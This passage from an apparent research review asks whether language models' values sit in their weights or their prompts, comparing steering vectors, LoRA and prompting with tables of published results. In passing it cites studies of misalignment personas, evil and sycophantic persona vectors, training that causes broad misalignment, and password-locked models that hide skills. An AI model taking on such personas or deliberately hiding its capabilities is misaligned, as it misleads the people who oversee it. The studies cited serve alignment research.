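Activations that vary much more in some directions than in others also inflate cosines. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) compared the direction for a misaligned character in a base model with the one in its post-trained version. Correcting for unequal variation reduced the cosine from about 0.80 to 0.31. The same correction might shrink the overlaps between intrinsic and prompted values.

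Researchers can avoid some of these problems by measuring change along a direction whose effect they already know. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026), training data that pushed a model's activations further along a vector for an evil character also made the trained model behave more like that character. This fits Liu and colleagues' finding that value vectors partly predict which other values training will change.

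In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) studied when such directions form by extracting vectors for four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) from 17 stages of a model's pretraining. Usable vectors appeared after about 0.22% of pretraining, though the one for humour took much longer to become effective. Vectors from early stages could still steer the finished chat model, although the earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with their final versions. Supervised fine-tuning made the model harder to steer towards impoliteness, and DPO did the same for evil and sycophancy. Post-training seems to have suppressed these traits without removing the directions that produce them. However, these traits are common online, so the results don't show that a model has a direction for an obscure community's outlook.

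The kind of training also matters. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) gave models the personas of historical figures and tested them on false claims the persona would have believed, such as that light travels through an invisible ether. For comparison, they also trained a model to be broadly misaligned and tested it on other false claims. They scored the claims with a classifier that reads the model's activations, on which false statements typically score 0 and true ones 1. These are the results for Llama-3.3-70B.

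| Training | Shift towards "true" | False claims defended when challenged |
|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% |
| Training that causes broad misalignment | 0.28 | 56% |

Neither prompting nor training on 300 answers did much to change how the model represented truth. Maiya and colleagues' more thorough method, Open Character Training, changed it somewhat more. So weights can change without much effect on what a model treats as true, which may be why some trained characters last better than others. The persona models still had the persona in their prompt during the test, so the results don't isolate the effect of training. The results also concern beliefs, not tastes such as a forum's sense of humor, which can't be scored as true or false.

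There is some evidence that fine-tuning generally changes a model's internals more than prompting does. *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems* (2026) used both methods to create six specialized versions of a model, and fine-tuning moved them 1.4 to 6.8 times further apart internally than prompting did. These versions specialized in types of thinking, not values, and a larger internal change isn't necessarily more useful.

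### A prompt as a change to activations

Researchers can measure what a prompt does inside a model by running the same answer through the model with and without the prompt and subtracting the activations. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) did this in *Steer Like the LLM* for answers that models wrote under various instructions, including to be sycophantic. The prompt changed the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others. Ordinary steering adds the same vector at every token, so it imitates prompting poorly.

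They then trained a small add-on to imitate the prompt. It adds one fixed vector z, but a simple formula decides how much of it to add at each token from the activations h:

change = max(0, w · h + b) × z

where w and b are learned numbers. This worked better than existing steering methods and compared well with prompting on two of three benchmarks. Heyman and Vandeputte caution that a single direction can't represent every instruction.

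LoRA training can have a very similar form. At rank 1, the added matrices B and A are single vectors, and they change a layer's output by (A · h) × B, which is also a fixed vector in an amount that depends on the activations h. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) found that one fixed vector extracted from LoRA training could reproduce much of the training's effect when applied in early layers, though less reliably and with worse generalization. *Why Steering Works* (2026) likewise describes both weight changes and steering as adding a vector to activations. We can therefore infer little about what kind of change was made from whether it was made in the prompt or in the weights.

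A single vector captures only part of what prompts do. In *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026) gave models the same texts or images with different instructions, such as naming a story's topic or its emotion. They then tried to transform the activations under one instruction into those under the other. Shifting all the activations by the same vector, then rotating and resizing them together, accounted for much of the change. But to nearly recover how the target instruction arranged the items, the transformation also had to mix dimensions and stretch them by different amounts.

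A community's prompt may do more than push every judgement in the same direction. For example, a history forum's prompt should make a model treat a confident answer without sources as more like spam than like a good answer. This changes how the model represents comments relative to each other. Adding the same value vector to every comment's activations can't do that within the layer where it is added, though later layers may respond differently to the shifted activations. Value vectors may therefore miss much of what a detailed community prompt does.

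### Prompting compared with direct steering

If the right vector could replace a prompt, a community could adjust the strength of a value without rewording anything. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* on personality, sentiment and features of language, at three levels of detail. From broadest to most exact, a target might be to express autonomy, to express it through self-directed choices, or to include the word "self-authored". The table shows their scores for Gemma-2-9B, averaged over the three subjects. Scores run from 0 to 4 and combine how well the model expresses the target, how well it follows the user's request and how fluently it writes.

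| Method | Broad target | More specific | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.19 | 1.18 | 0.07 |
| Prompt with an instruction | 2.96 | 3.21 | 3.12 |
| Prompt with three examples | 3.02 | 3.22 | 3.12 |
| Difference-in-means vector | 3.00 | 2.85 | 0.09 |
| Trained steering vector | 3.02 | 2.72 | 1.92 |

Prompting scored 3.10 to 3.12 overall, compared with 2.56 for the best steering method. Most of that lead came from targets that required exact wording, where a prompt can state the word. On broad targets, which are more like values, the best steering methods matched prompting in Gemma. In Qwen and Llama, they matched a plain instruction but not a prompt with examples. Community norms range from broad ones, such as being kind to newcomers, to exact ones, such as putting a particular tag in a post's title, and steering is clearly unsuited to the exact ones.

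In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026) studied how well steering can change one value without changing others. Their models answered questions about climate change with an emphasis on accuracy, economics, social justice or future generations. The steering vectors for these values overlapped heavily, with cosine similarities of 0.70 to 0.85 in one model, so changing one value also changed the others.

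Pan and colleagues corrected for this by subtracting some of the other vectors. Suppose two vectors have length 1 and a cosine of 0.7, so adding one unit of the first also moves the activations 0.7 units along the second. Adding 1.96 units of the first and subtracting 1.37 units of the second moves them 1.96 − 0.7 × 1.37 = 1 unit along the first and 0.7 × 1.96 − 1.37 = 0 units along the second.

The score is how often judges thought an answer emphasized the target value more than the unsteered answer did, minus the average of the same figure for the other three values. On a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the correction raised the score from 5.9 to 14.0 points, and a prompt reached 16.9. The difference between the prompt and corrected steering was not statistically significant (p = 0.23), but with only 200 questions, a modest advantage for prompting could easily have gone undetected. Using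 both methods reached 27.7 points, so they seem to complement each other. The prompt's strength varied by a factor of two depending on its wording, so steering might be most useful for fine adjustments.

Pan and colleagues also found that the directions that best detected whether a question involved a value were nearly perpendicular to those that steered answers towards it, with cosines of 0.01 to 0.09. So a researcher who can read a value from a model's activations may not have found what makes the model act on it.

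### Three meanings of where values reside

Saying that a model's values are "in the weights" or "in the prompt" can mean several things. Selection, as Bigelow and colleagues describe it, helps to separate them:

p(answer | prompt) = Σ p(answer | outlook) × p(outlook | prompt)

The sum runs over all the outlooks a model can adopt. The last term depends on how probable each outlook was before the prompt and how well it explains the prompt.

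A model's values may reside in its weights or its context, and there are three ways to interpret this. They may be in the weights as a repertoire, meaning the outlooks the model can adopt and the answers it would give under each. They may be in the weights as a default, meaning the probability of each outlook before any prompt. Or they may be in the context as a selection, meaning the evidence that makes one outlook more likely than the rest. Selection also depends on the weights, because they determine how strongly the model responds to that evidence.

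These readings can all be true at once, but they imply different changes when a model adapts to a community. In a made-up example, a model has a strict outlook, under which it removes 90% of comments with swearing, and a relaxed one, under which it removes 10%. By default it is strict 80% of the time, so it removes 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of these comments. A forum that doesn't mind swearing could reduce this to 18% in three ways.

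| | Removed after the change | Removed without the forum's prompt | Removed when asked to be strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A prompt makes the relaxed outlook 90% likely | 18% | 74% | 90% |
| Training makes the relaxed outlook 90% likely by default | 18% | 18% | 90% |
| Training makes the strict outlook remove only 20% | 18% | 18% | 20% |

The last column assumes that the request replaces any earlier prompt and fully selects the strict outlook. An ordinary test of the adapted model gives 18% in every case. Removing the prompt distinguishes selection from the two kinds of training, and asking for the old outlook distinguishes a changed default from a changed repertoire. Few studies comparing prompting with training have run this last test, although it doesn't require access to the model's activations.

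The existing evidence fits different explanations for different values. The early persona vectors support the idea that models have a repertoire of common traits, and the suppression of those vectors in post-training supports the idea that the default is separate. Bhatia and colleagues observed changes in the default stance during supervised fine-tuning, but they didn't test whether the repertoire changed too. The lasting false beliefs that Slocum and colleagues trained into a model are harder to explain without some new content in the weights, because no model could have known those claims beforehand.

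A prompt may succeed by supplying something the model lacked, such as the college friends' norm about bad news, so its success doesn't show that the model had nothing to learn. In that case, the model learns the norm in its activations, and only for that conversation.

Successful training also doesn't show that the model lacked the values beforehand. In the case described in the second row of the table, training changes only the model's default, much as training the password-locked models restored skills they already had.

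A more direct test would be to train a model on one forum's decisions and measure how its activations on ordinary comments change. Researchers would subtract the average change from training on other forums, to remove the general effect of fine-tuning, and add the remainder to the original model's activations. If the original model then judged new comments as the trained one does, including comments involving norms that the training cases didn't cover, it could probably already produce the forum's judgements and only needed to be steered towards them.

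If the vector failed, the result would be harder to interpret. The forum's values might be new to the model, or they might require the kind of rearrangement that Cheng and Kriegeskorte found, which no single vector can provide. Researchers could check for the second possibility by repeating the test on a forum whose norms the model already follows when given only the forum's name. If the vector failed there too, the cause would be the method rather than a gap in the model's knowledge.
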